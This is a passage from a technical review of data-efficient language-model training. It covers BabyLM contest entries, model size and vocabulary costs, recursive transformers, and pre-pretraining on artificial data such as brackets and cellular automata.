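Keeping related text together may matter more than sorting it by difficulty. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, continued training a model on either coherent passages or the same passages with their segments shuffled. It averaged 44.1 on seven tests with coherent text and 43.1 with shuffled text. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, joined neighbouring examples, which mostly come from a related context, into 512-word passages. This raised the average score from 39.5 to 45.8. They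 suggest it helped because some examples are very short, such as "Right." But the whole improvement came from tasks with further training on labelled examples, and scores on tasks without this training fell slightly in English and Dutch.

### Entries from 2026

On 8 September 2026, the highest score on the public Strict-Small leaderboard, which is separate from the official awards, was 42.25, an average over nine measures. The top model came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that Yang and colleagues assigned to do the research largely by itself. The model is a masked language model with about 36 million parameters, and part of its training text pairs passages with shorter restatements of the same content. The best eight entries from other publishers scored between 40.67 and 41.80.

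Those margins are small. Yang and colleagues' last improvement raised the score by about 0.13 over ordinary further training, with two runs of each. All four runs started from the same trained model, so they provide little evidence of how much the score would vary if training began from a new seed.

Qiushi's model follows DeBERTa-v2, a masked transformer whose attention represents a word's content and position separately. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overall winner of a similar contest in Chinese also used DeBERTa-v2, with an added task of predicting pronunciations in pinyin. GPT-BERT uses the same kind of attention. However, a more direct comparison gives little support for the idea that small corpora need this design.

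Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, compared GPT-2 and DeBERTa-v2, each with an ordinary tokenizer and with a method that learns how to split words during training. These are the averages on six tests without further training:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-2, learned splitting | 47.2 | 50.8 |
| DeBERTa-v2 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| DeBERTa-v2, learned splitting | 46.5 | 53.7 |

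With an ordinary tokenizer, DeBERTa-v2 had no clear advantage on either corpus. With learned splitting, it had the best score on 100 million words but not on 10 million, so the better architecture depended on both the tokenizer and the amount of text. The differences at 10 million words are small enough that a different random seed might reverse them.

Another entry, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026), combined ordinary attention with relational attention. In ordinary attention, a position retrieves a description of an earlier word. In relational attention, it retrieves a description of how the two words relate, with a label for the source. A verb could use this to find its subject without depending on which noun the subject is. After training on 10 million words, the combined models beat matched standard transformers on BLiMP,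 with the largest gains on structural phenomena such as subject–verb agreement. Giving more of the attention to relations brought no further improvement. The experiments used no weight decay, so the gain over a more strongly regularised transformer may be smaller.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen et al., 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Edman and Fraser's model led the track when they submitted it. They found that a transformer four times larger was slightly better in all three languages before fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned all of its parameters, its overall average was only 36.2, compared with 48.5 for the smaller model. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the larger model reached 49.3.

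Edman and Fraser attribute the collapse to overfitting, but they give no training losses, and an optimisation failure would produce the same scores. The Chinese fine-tuning score fell to 20.3, the same score as an early version of the smaller model. This may be the score of a model that has learned nothing from fine-tuning, as happened in the failed attempts to fine-tune BERT on a small data set.

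### The best size depends on the test

Comparisons between contest entries cannot isolate the effect of size, because the entries differ in many other ways. Gülbahar and colleagues varied size more systematically, training 12-layer transformers with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10, 25, 50 and 100 million words, always for ten epochs. They tested the models on BLiMP, COMPS and LAMBADA. On LAMBADA, they counted an answer as right if every token of the missing word was among the model's five best guesses.

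Grammar scores on BLiMP rose with model size, then levelled off fairly early, with the clearest declines on the smallest corpora. COMPS scores kept rising over much of the size range, especially with 50 or 100 million words. On LAMBADA, the advantage of larger models increased as the corpus grew. The same pattern appeared on ordinary web text.

The researchers suggest that COMPS depends more on stored associations between concepts and their properties, so adding parameters keeps helping for longer. This is plausible because a grammatical rule applies to thousands of sentences, but a fact about otters has to be stored separately. However, models trained on 10 million words scored only about 53% on COMPS, barely above guessing, so results at that size are weak evidence about concept knowledge.

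Training loss fell steadily as the models grew, even where test scores declined. The declines were therefore not optimisation failures, and overfitting is the likely cause.

A model with 28.7 million parameters had the best average over the three tests when trained on 10 million words. On 100 million words, the largest model in the sweep did best, so a still larger one might have done better. The best model size grew at least 42-fold while the corpus grew tenfold. The penalty laws that Lovelace and colleagues fitted would predict only a three- to sixfold increase for a fixed number of epochs.

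The tests may explain part of this. On the smaller corpus, COMPS is close to chance and LAMBADA scores are about 13%, so grammar strongly influences which model ranks best. Weight decay may also contribute. The decay used by Gülbahar and colleagues would halve a parameter in about 350 steps if it acted at every step, but they applied it only when the training step was already shrinking the parameter. An epoch takes about 400 steps on 10 million words and 4,000 on 100 million, so on the larger corpus a memorised passage has ten times as long to fade before the model sees it again.

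These best sizes also come from a single training recipe. The researchers did not retune the learning rate or weight decay for each size, and Kim and colleagues had found that stronger weight decay could reverse the ranking of large and small models. Scores may also change little with model size on 10 million words. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) reports similar scores on most tests for models with 58 million and 705 million parameters trained on that much text.

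### What a vocabulary costs

A narrow transformer spends a surprising share of its parameters on its vocabulary. One table turns each token into a list of numbers, and another turns the final list into a score for every possible next token. With 32,768 tokens in the vocabulary and lists of 384 numbers, the two tables hold

2 × 32,768 × 384 = 25.2 million parameters

At a width of 384, the tables hold 61% of the network's 41.1 million parameters. At a width of 3,072, they hold 201 million of 1.22 billion, or 17%. Making the network eight times wider multiplies the tables' parameters by 8 but the layers' by about 64, because most of a layer's parameters connect every number in one list to every number in another, and both lists become eight times longer.

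Factorised embeddings make the tables smaller without making the layers narrower. Each token gets a shorter list, perhaps 192 numbers, and a shared set of weights expands it to the full width. At a width of 384, each table then needs

32,768 × 192 + 192 × 384 = 6.4 million parameters

instead of 12.6 million. The network shrinks to 28.7 million parameters, 44% of them in the tables.

Factorising the embeddings hardly changed a standard transformer's average score, which was 45.07 with factorisation and 44.93 without. The best list length again depended on the test. Lists of only 64 numbers gave the highest grammar score, 70.5, but the lowest LAMBADA score, 9.8. A short list may be enough to record that a word is a plural noun, but not enough to distinguish it from thousands of other nouns.

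### One block applied many times

Gülbahar and colleagues then separated the amount of computation from the number of parameters. An ordinary 16-layer transformer has 16 different blocks, each with its own attention mechanism and feed-forward network. Their recursive transformer has one block and applies it 16 times:

h₀ = embedding of the token

hᵣ = F(hᵣ₋₁), for r = 1 to R

Here h is the list of numbers at each position, F is the shared block and R is the number of repeats. The output after the last repeat gives the next-token probabilities. Attention works as usual in every repeat, so information can keep moving between words. Each repeat has its own values for a few parameters that rescale and shift the numbers, so the block can behave slightly differently each time.

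This network is recurrent through its depth. It reuses its weights from layer to layer on the same words, rather than from one word to the next as an LSTM does.

The table gives averages over three seeds. The "average" column covers all three tests.

| Model | Words | Parameters | BLiMP | COMPS | LAMBADA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, factorised | 10 million | 28.7M | 70.1 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
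| Recursive, 16 repeats | 10 million | 27.6M | 71.0 | 53.0 | 13.5 | 45.8 |
| Standard | 100 million | 1.22B | 79.7 | 60.7 | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| Recursive, 24 repeats | 100 million | 124M | 80.1 | 58.7 | 47.0 | 61.9 |
| Recursive, 24 repeats | 100 million | 404M | 80.7 | 60.3 | 50.8 | 63.9 |

The recursive models improved the average score by 0.7 points on 10 million words and 0.5 on 100 million. The smaller recursive model trained on 100 million words, with a tenth of the standard model's parameters, beat it on grammar but lost on the other two tests. Repeating a block adds computation but no room to store more associations, so this result fits the idea that concept knowledge needs more storage than grammar does.

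Factorised embeddings matter more in the recursive model than in the standard transformer. Removing them doubled the recursive model's parameter count but lowered its score after training on 10 million words by 1.3 points to 44.9, no better than a standard model's. That experiment used a single seed, but the drop is larger than the gain from recursion itself.

On 10 million words, the recursive model needs about 15 times as much arithmetic as the standard one, though training took only 21 minutes on one graphics processor. To test whether a standard model would also benefit from the extra computation, Gülbahar and colleagues trained one for 146 epochs instead of ten, and its average fell from 45.1 to 41.5. On 100 million words, training for 50 epochs lowered the standard model's average from 63.5 to 56.7.

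However, training for more epochs is a poor way to use the extra computation, particularly without retuning weight decay. The computation needed to train one recursive model could train about 14 standard models of the same size, and Kim and colleagues had found that averaging several models' predictions lowers the loss substantially. Such an ensemble would be a stronger baseline, but Gülbahar and colleagues did not test one.

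Gülbahar and colleagues compared their models with earlier BabyLM entries on five tests. Among models trained on 100 million words, the recursive models averaged 59.8 and 59.9, and a mostly autoregressive GPT-BERT averaged 58.2. Among those trained on 10 million, the recursive model averaged 52.1, GPT-BERT 54.4 and AMLM-Hard-Decay 56.0. Almost all of the gap on the smaller corpus comes from one test, Entity Tracking. Without that test, the three models average between 58.9 and 59.3. They treat Entity Tracking with caution because GPT-BERT scored higher on it after training on 10 million words than on 100 million.

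RecGPT-10M, apparently from Gülbahar, was among the leading entries on the 2026 leaderboard in September, with a score of 41.53. Recursion is therefore competitive in practice, even if its measured advantage over a standard transformer is modest.

### Beyond sixteen repeats

On 10 million words, scores rose as the number of repeats increased from 4 to 16, then fell slightly at 32. Additional repeats add almost no parameters, so they barely increase the model's capacity to memorise the corpus. Gülbahar and colleagues suspect that the extra repeats make training harder instead.

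A small change in a shared block affects every repeat. If each repeat enlarged the effect by 10%, the effect would be 4.6 times as large after 16 repeats and 21 times as large after 32. Training steps that suit a shallow network could then be far too large for a deep one. If the block instead changes its input very little, the network is stable but the additional repeats have little effect.

The training loss would help show whether this is an optimisation failure or overfitting, but the researchers report only test scores for this comparison. The decline may also be partly due to chance. The model with 16 repeats scored 46.2 in the sweep, which used one seed, but averaged 45.8 over three seeds.

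Some predictions seem to need many repeats. In the largest recursive model, which has 24, the most probable next token was recorded after every repeat. About half of the predictions had settled by repeat 16, but 19% changed at the last one. A model that could stop early on easy words might therefore save a good deal of computing while still using the later repeats where they matter.

Fan and colleagues tried a similar idea with GPT-BERT. Their models have four layers and run the input through the whole stack up to 12 times. These looped models have 12.2 million parameters, compared with 29.9 million for a model with 12 separate layers.

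| Layers | BLiMP | Entity Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 70.5 | 22.9 |
| 4 layers, 1 pass | 65.1 | 17.4 |
| 4 layers, 3 passes | 71.2 | 16.5 |
| 4 layers, 6 passes | 70.5 | 28.7 |
| 4 layers, 12 passes | 71.2 | 15.8 |

Three passes involve as many layer calculations as 12 separate layers, and were enough to match their grammar score with less than half the parameters. Further passes did not consistently improve the grammar score, although the training loss kept falling a little. So in this experiment the scores levelled off without an optimisation failure.

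Fan and colleagues suggest that four sets of weights may be too few to keep track of several objects and their states, but the evidence is weak. Most of the looped models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, the one with six passes did better than the model with separate layers, and each result comes from a single seed. On 100 million words, one of Gülbahar and colleagues' recursive models also scored higher than GPT-BERT on Entity Tracking (34.4 against 30.9), so sharing weights does not always harm this ability.

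Small recursive networks have also done well on puzzles such as Sudoku. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) learn these tasks from small training sets by applying a compact network repeatedly. Gülbahar and colleagues cite them as examples of the same principle outside language, but they are only indirect evidence about language models. A Sudoku has one correct solution, determined by a few fixed rules. Training supplies the full solution, and the network can improve a draft answer with each repeat. In text, the next word is often uncertain, and predicting it takes knowledge of thousands of words and the things they describe. More repeats can help a network use what it has learned, but they cannot supply facts missing from the corpus.

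## Teaching a model abstract structure before it sees the corpus

A small corpus leaves out much of what a model needs, but training on other data first might supply some of it. Artificial data, which is very easy to produce, might teach general structure, such as how to link a word to an earlier one, although facts about otters still have to come from text about otters.

### How abstraction saves data

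In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, the psychologists Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) studied how learners acquire expectations that guide later learning. The usual example uses bags of marbles. A learner who knows only that bags hold black or white marbles draws one black marble from a new bag. If the learner considered every proportion of black marbles equally likely beforehand, the next marble is black with probability 2/3. A learner who has found that earlier bags nearly always held a single colour can put that probability at about 0.92.

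Both figures come from one formula. After b black and w white marbles,

P(next is black) = (b + a)/(b + w + 2a)

The number a describes bags in general by setting a Beta(a, a) prior on each bag's proportion of black marbles. With a = 1 every proportion is equally likely, and with a = 0.1 most bags are nearly all one colour. The learner with a = 1 would need ten black marbles in a row to predict black with probability 0.92, nine more than the learner with a = 0.1, which has the abstraction.

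The learner can infer a from earlier bags. Two marbles from the same bag match with probability 2/3 if a is 1 and 11/12 if a is 0.1. If the learner draws two marbles from each of ten bags and every pair matches, the evidence favours a = 0.1 over a = 1 by 24 to 1. That nearly settles which value is right, although two black marbles from one bag would by themselves justify only a 0.75 probability that the next marble from that bag is black.

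In *Learning a Theory of Causality*, Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2011) simulated a learner that had to work out what causes what in several separate systems, along with a general theory of causality that applied to all of them. The learner often found the general theory before it had worked out the individual systems, because every system provided evidence for the theory. They called this the "blessing of abstraction".

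The blessing of abstraction requires that the bags have something in common and that the learner draw at least twice from some of them, since the first marble from a bag is equally likely to be black under either value of a. The right abstraction must also be among the possibilities the learner considers. Kemp and colleagues accept that some of these general expectations must be innate.

A wrong abstraction increases the amount of data a learner needs. The table shows the learner's average loss, in nats, when it predicts the second marble from a bag after drawing one.

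| Actual bag | Learner with a = 1 | Learner with a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All one colour | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Half black, half white | 0.75 | 1.29 |

This learner recovers quickly because both values of a give a prediction of 0.5 after one marble of each colour. A neural network that starts with the wrong structure may take much longer.

### Turning a prior into starting weights

*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2025) tries to give a network useful expectations about language. It starts with a Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi that builds artificial languages from a few basic operations, such as joining strings or repeating them. For example, repeating AB gives the language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. In this model, languages that need fewer operations are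 more probable.

They then used meta-learning, which trains a network to be easy to train. The program draws a language from the Bayesian model and trains a copy of the network on a few of its strings. It tests the copy on other strings from that language, then adjusts the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would do better. If the copy takes a single training step, the update is

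θ ← θ − β∇L_test(θ − α∇L_train(θ))

Here θ is the starting weights, and α and β are step sizes.

An example with one parameter shows how a good starting point helps. Suppose the parameter's best value is 4 for some languages and 6 for others, and each training step halves the remaining distance. Starting from 5, three steps end 0.125 from the right value. Starting from 0, they end 0.5 or 0.75 away. With enough steps, both starts would get close to the right value. Real networks have many solutions, so the starting point can also determine which one training finds, as it did for the image classifiers that started from memorised labels.

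McCoy and Griffiths tested their LSTM on 56 languages left out of the meta-learning. An LSTM that started from random weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach the same score. The meta-trained LSTM needed about as many as the Bayesian model and took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took between a minute and a week.

The benefit was much smaller on English. LSTMs trained on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children reached a perplexity of 19.67 from the meta-learned start and 19.75 from a random one, a difference of 0.004 nats per word. The gain was larger for small networks with little text. With 64 hidden units and about 270,000 words, meta-learning lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2, a difference of 0.11 nats per word.

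Training on artificial languages first had little effect on large networks with little text, the combination most prone to overfitting. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a large network needs a fair amount of English to adapt its many parameters from artificial languages to a natural one. The method also worked less well for transformers than for LSTMs.

Some of the improvement was on the kinds of sentence that the artificial languages would be expected to help with. The meta-trained network coped better with phrases nested several deep, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". Without these nested sentences, the two networks scored almost the same on one of the grammar tests (73.3% against 73.2%). The meta-trained network's perplexity also fell more when a sentence followed an exact copy of itself, which helps on this corpus because parents repeat themselves.

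### A prior or a good starting point

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, dispute that the network acquired a prior. A Bayesian prior remains part of the objective throughout learning, as the network's description length does in minimum description length training. But meta-learning changes only the starting weights, and the training that follows minimises the plain loss.

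They also point out that the original training lasted only 6 to 15 epochs per language on the small training sets they examined. When they extended it to about 55 epochs, the loss on new strings rose while the training loss fell. This happened to some degree in all 56 languages, most clearly where the test set contained few strings from the training set.

The original score did not reveal another failure because it covers only the 25 most frequent strings of a language. After training on 1,000 strings of aⁿbⁿ, the network had a perfect score but predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38. Training on 100,000 strings raised that limit only to n = 45.

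The best result in this test, n = 51, came after training on ten strings, the longest of which had n = 4. So the starting weights contained something close to a counter, and further training did not make it exact. This supports Well and colleagues' objection to the word "prior", but also shows that the network had learned more than a list of short strings.

In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms Rather Than Bayesian Priors* (2025), Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz found that meta-learning on one well-chosen language could help as much as meta-learning on 5,000. They concluded that meta-learning gives a network reusable mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simple languages.

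Another comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations do not support the claim of rapid learning of English. The gain on the full corpus was only 0.004 nats, which gives some support to this objection.

### Brackets before English

A simpler method is to train a model on artificial text, a stage called pre-pretraining, before training it on natural text as usual. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty et al., 2025) compared four artificial languages for this stage, using a transformer with 160 million parameters that then trained on about 665 million tokens of web text.

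| First-stage language | Example | Loss on web text, compared with no first stage |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | ((())) | Lower |
| Many kinds, properly nested | ([{}]) | Lower |
| Many kinds, allowed to cross | ([{])} | Lowest |
| A string and its copy | 123123 | Higher |

They had predicted that a language would be useful if it contained nested dependencies, as English does, and was easy for a transformer to learn in a way that extends to longer strings. Crossing brackets meet both conditions. The network needs only a separate count for each kind of bracket, whereas nested brackets require it to track which kind opened last. But four languages are a small sample for testing this theory, and the nested brackets helped despite failing the second condition.

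Several controls support the claim that the structure of the brackets mattered. Training on random strings in the first stage made the later loss worse. Hu and colleagues also generated imitations of the bracket text that matched how often single symbols, pairs or triples occurred but did not follow the bracket rule. All of the imitations worked less well than the real bracket text, and the closest imitation worked best among them. The crossing brackets helped most when the first stage lasted 500 training steps, or about 30 million tokens, and longer first stages were worse.

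In a larger test with a billion parameters, the bracket-trained model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to match a model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text, a 33% reduction. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of web text. But the models saw all of the web text only once, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model trains repeatedly on a small corpus.

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, note that the 33% came from a single run. They repeated the experiment in six European languages with two tokenizers and three seeds. For their smallest models, they tried 48 combinations of natural language, tokenizer and bracket language:

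- In 20 combinations, the first stage helped with all three seeds.
- In 6, it hurt with all three.
- In the other 22, whether it helped depended on the seed.

If each result had been a coin toss, about 6 combinations would have shown three gains, so the tendency to help is probably real. English had consistent gains in 7 of its 8 combinations. The tokenizer mattered a great deal. Of the 20 consistent gains, 15 came with Llama 3's tokenizer and only 5 with Gemma 3's. The researchers wrote each bracket as a number, and Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so a model using it never received a bracket as a single symbol.

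### Automata and the scale of the starting weights

Artificial data need not resemble language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses grids of 12 by 12 cells in ten colours. At each step, a small random neural network sets every cell's new colour based on the colours around it. A language model receives the successive grids as tokens and predicts what comes next. Every sequence follows a different rule, so the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

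They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 164 million such tokens and then on nine billion tokens of web text. Its perplexity was 13.82, compared with 14.66 without the first stage and 14.36 when the first stage used brackets instead. A first stage of ordinary text did not help. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports larger savings from other simple algorithms. Its models reached the same loss with 55% of the natural-language data, or 67% of the code, when artificial data made up as little as 0.1 to 0.3% of training.

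The scale of the weights cannot explain the gain from training on automata first. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving a 400-million-parameter model random weights with the same basic statistics as the weights after automata training. Its perplexity was 17.77, compared with 17.83 from ordinary initialization and 16.32 when the model was first trained on automata.

The scale of the embeddings may explain much of the benefit from training on automata first. The embeddings are reinitialized after that stage because the vocabulary changes. Lee and colleagues drew them with a standard deviation of 1, fifty times the value used in most of the network. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated the 400-million-parameter experiment and found that the automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%. They then reduced the embeddings' standard deviation to 0.02. This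 change alone lowered perplexity by 9.0% in the model trained without automata, and adding the automata then made no difference.

The two results are compatible. The first stage may have taught the network something that compensated for badly scaled embeddings, which would have helped less when the embeddings were well scaled. Stern and colleagues did not retune the amount of automata data for the new scale, so they may have missed a small remaining benefit.

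### Whether the extra computing is worth it

Stern and colleagues also trained a 336-million-parameter model on small amounts of text, using the best of three schemes for setting the starting weights for each method. Training first on brackets or automata still lowered the loss with 50 or 100 million tokens of web text, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion. This is the best evidence that a first stage can help when text is scarce, because a poor choice of starting weights cannot explain the benefit.

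In that test the first stage was additional training. When the researchers fixed the total computing at 10¹⁸ operations, the first stage no longer helped. With 100 million unique tokens, using 1, 5 or 10% of the computing for artificial data always gave a higher loss than using all of it for more passes over the real text.

However, that comparison covers only light repetition. The best models had 561 to 708 million parameters, so the budget allowed only two or three passes over the corpus, and text repeated so few times is almost as good as fresh text. Artificial data might compare better with a fortieth pass than with a third, but the experiment did not test this.

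Earlier studies had tried to rule out extra computing as an explanation by training a control model on ordinary text in the first stage. That control may have been too weak, because Hu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser's running averages between the two stages. Stern and colleagues found that such a restart raised the final loss when both stages used ordinary text, so they recommend running the control without one.

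### Grammar or copying

Hu and colleagues found some support for the idea that brackets teach a model about nested phrases, which should improve its grammar. They identified the half of the attention heads (the parallel attention mechanisms in each layer) that mattered most for the brackets. After the model had trained on web text, keeping only those heads preserved its predictions better than keeping a random half. Scores on the grammar test BLiMP also rose, but this happened with all four artificial languages, including the copying language, which has no nested structure.

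Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested the idea on much larger runs, with up to 7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. In their main experiments, they trained models of three sizes first on crossing brackets and then on one of four mixtures of text. The average score on ten general tests rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations of size and mixture. On BLiMP, only one gain was larger than the ordinary variation between checkpoints.

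The more consistent improvement was in predicting a list of nouns that had appeared earlier in the passage. The loss on this test fell in all 12 cases, and in 7 of them by more than the variation between checkpoints. Cellular automata, which have no nesting, improved scores on the general tests about as much as brackets did. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the useful skill is retrieving something from an earlier position. Both tasks require this, since a closing bracket depends on an earlier opening one and a cell depends on the same part of the previous grid.

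Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on automata had 22 times as many attention heads that support copying as models with random weights. Such a head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If "fish" followed "the" earlier in a passage, the head helps predict "fish" the next time "the" appears. Riazhskykh and colleagues expected crossing brackets to help most with text in which grammatical dependencies cross, but found no stable relationship.

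Copying of this kind is still an abstraction, because it works for any token, but it is not a rule of grammar. It also doesn't explain every result. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, training first on a language made entirely of strings and their copies raised the loss on web text, even though such a language should be ideal practice for copying. They had predicted this because transformers have difficulty learning the copying language in a general form, so the model may never have learned the skill.

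It is also unclear how much of what a model learns from artificial data survives the switch to natural text. Stern and colleagues found that the loss on the artificial data rose as soon as training on web text began. Mixing artificial data into every batch prevented this but did not significantly improve predictions of web text. Forgetting the details of brackets does not prove that the model lost the underlying skill, but the loss on computer code also rose when the model trained on code first, even though code shares many tokens with ordinary text.

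### Starting with the wrong structure

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried a task called Set, in which the model removes duplicates from a list, so that 1 2 2 becomes 1 2. The model trained on it for 500 steps and then on 21 billion tokens of natural text over 10,000 steps. Its average score on the general tests was still 7.2 points lower than without the Set training, and the score was lower on all four mixtures of text.

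They suggest that Set does not teach retrieval, because the model only has to record which tokens have appeared. That would explain a lack of benefit, but not so much harm. The first stage may have left the weights in a region that later training could not easily escape. Training losses on the natural text would help show whether the model failed to fit that text or fitted it well but settled on a solution that generalises poorly. Each Set result comes from a single run, though the same damage on four mixtures is unlikely to be chance.

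### Building syntax into the network

Another approach is to design the network around phrases. In *Transformer Grammars* (2022), Sartran and colleagues trained a transformer to produce each sentence together with its syntax tree. When a phrase such as "the old fish" is complete, the network condenses it into a single list of numbers, and later words can attend to that list but not to the phrase's individual words. This improved both the model's predictions of single sentences and its scores on tests of syntax.

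Predictions of whole documents got worse because condensing each finished sentence discards details that later sentences need. This fits the evidence that copying matters, since a network cannot easily repeat an unusual name if it no longer has access to the exact word. The method also needs a tree for every training sentence, which may be hard to obtain for a language with little text.

StructFormer avoids that requirement by inferring a tree from plain text and using it to guide attention. Momen, Arps and Kallmeyer entered several versions in the first BabyLM Challenge in 2023. These versions beat the organisers' ordinary masked transformer on some of the 39 tasks, but not consistently. StructFormer has to learn the trees from the same small corpus, so it may guide attention to the wrong words. The tree-based networks that followed the hierarchical rule in McCoy, Frank and Linzen's experiments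 had received the correct tree for every sentence.
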